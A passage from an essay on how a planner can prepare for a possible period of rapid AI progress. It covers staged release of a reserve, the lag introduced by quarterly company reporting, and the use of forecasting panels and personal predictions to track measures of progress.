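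If the first two signs turn out to be false alarms, the planner still has 70 per cent of the reserve. If the leading companies stop publishing after the second sign, the planner has at least spent 30 per cent, whereas someone waiting for the fourth would have spent nothing. The planner should also decide in advance what to do if a company that used to report its figures every few months suddenly stops. That is a reason to ask questions, and possibly to make the next payment.

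Waiting for two readings in a row would have prevented a mistake over Mythos, but it takes time. If companies report every three months and need a month to prepare each report, the second reading comes out four to seven months after progress speeds up. That could be more than half of Cotra's 12-month window. With monthly readings published two weeks later, the delay falls to between six and eleven weeks. Getting companies to report more often may therefore help a planner more than another forecast of the date.

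Steps like these also help someone whose probability of being in crunch time stays near Hadshar's 48 per cent, because a planner can take them without becoming sure. The planner does need good measures, and will sometimes have to replace one that has reached its ceiling. Cotra likes asking experts to make specific predictions and then checking who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that does this, with 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and successful forecasters answering questions about the next six months, the next year and the next five years. A planner could do the same on a small scale by writing down the result they expect on each measure in six months, and what they will do if the actual result is higher.
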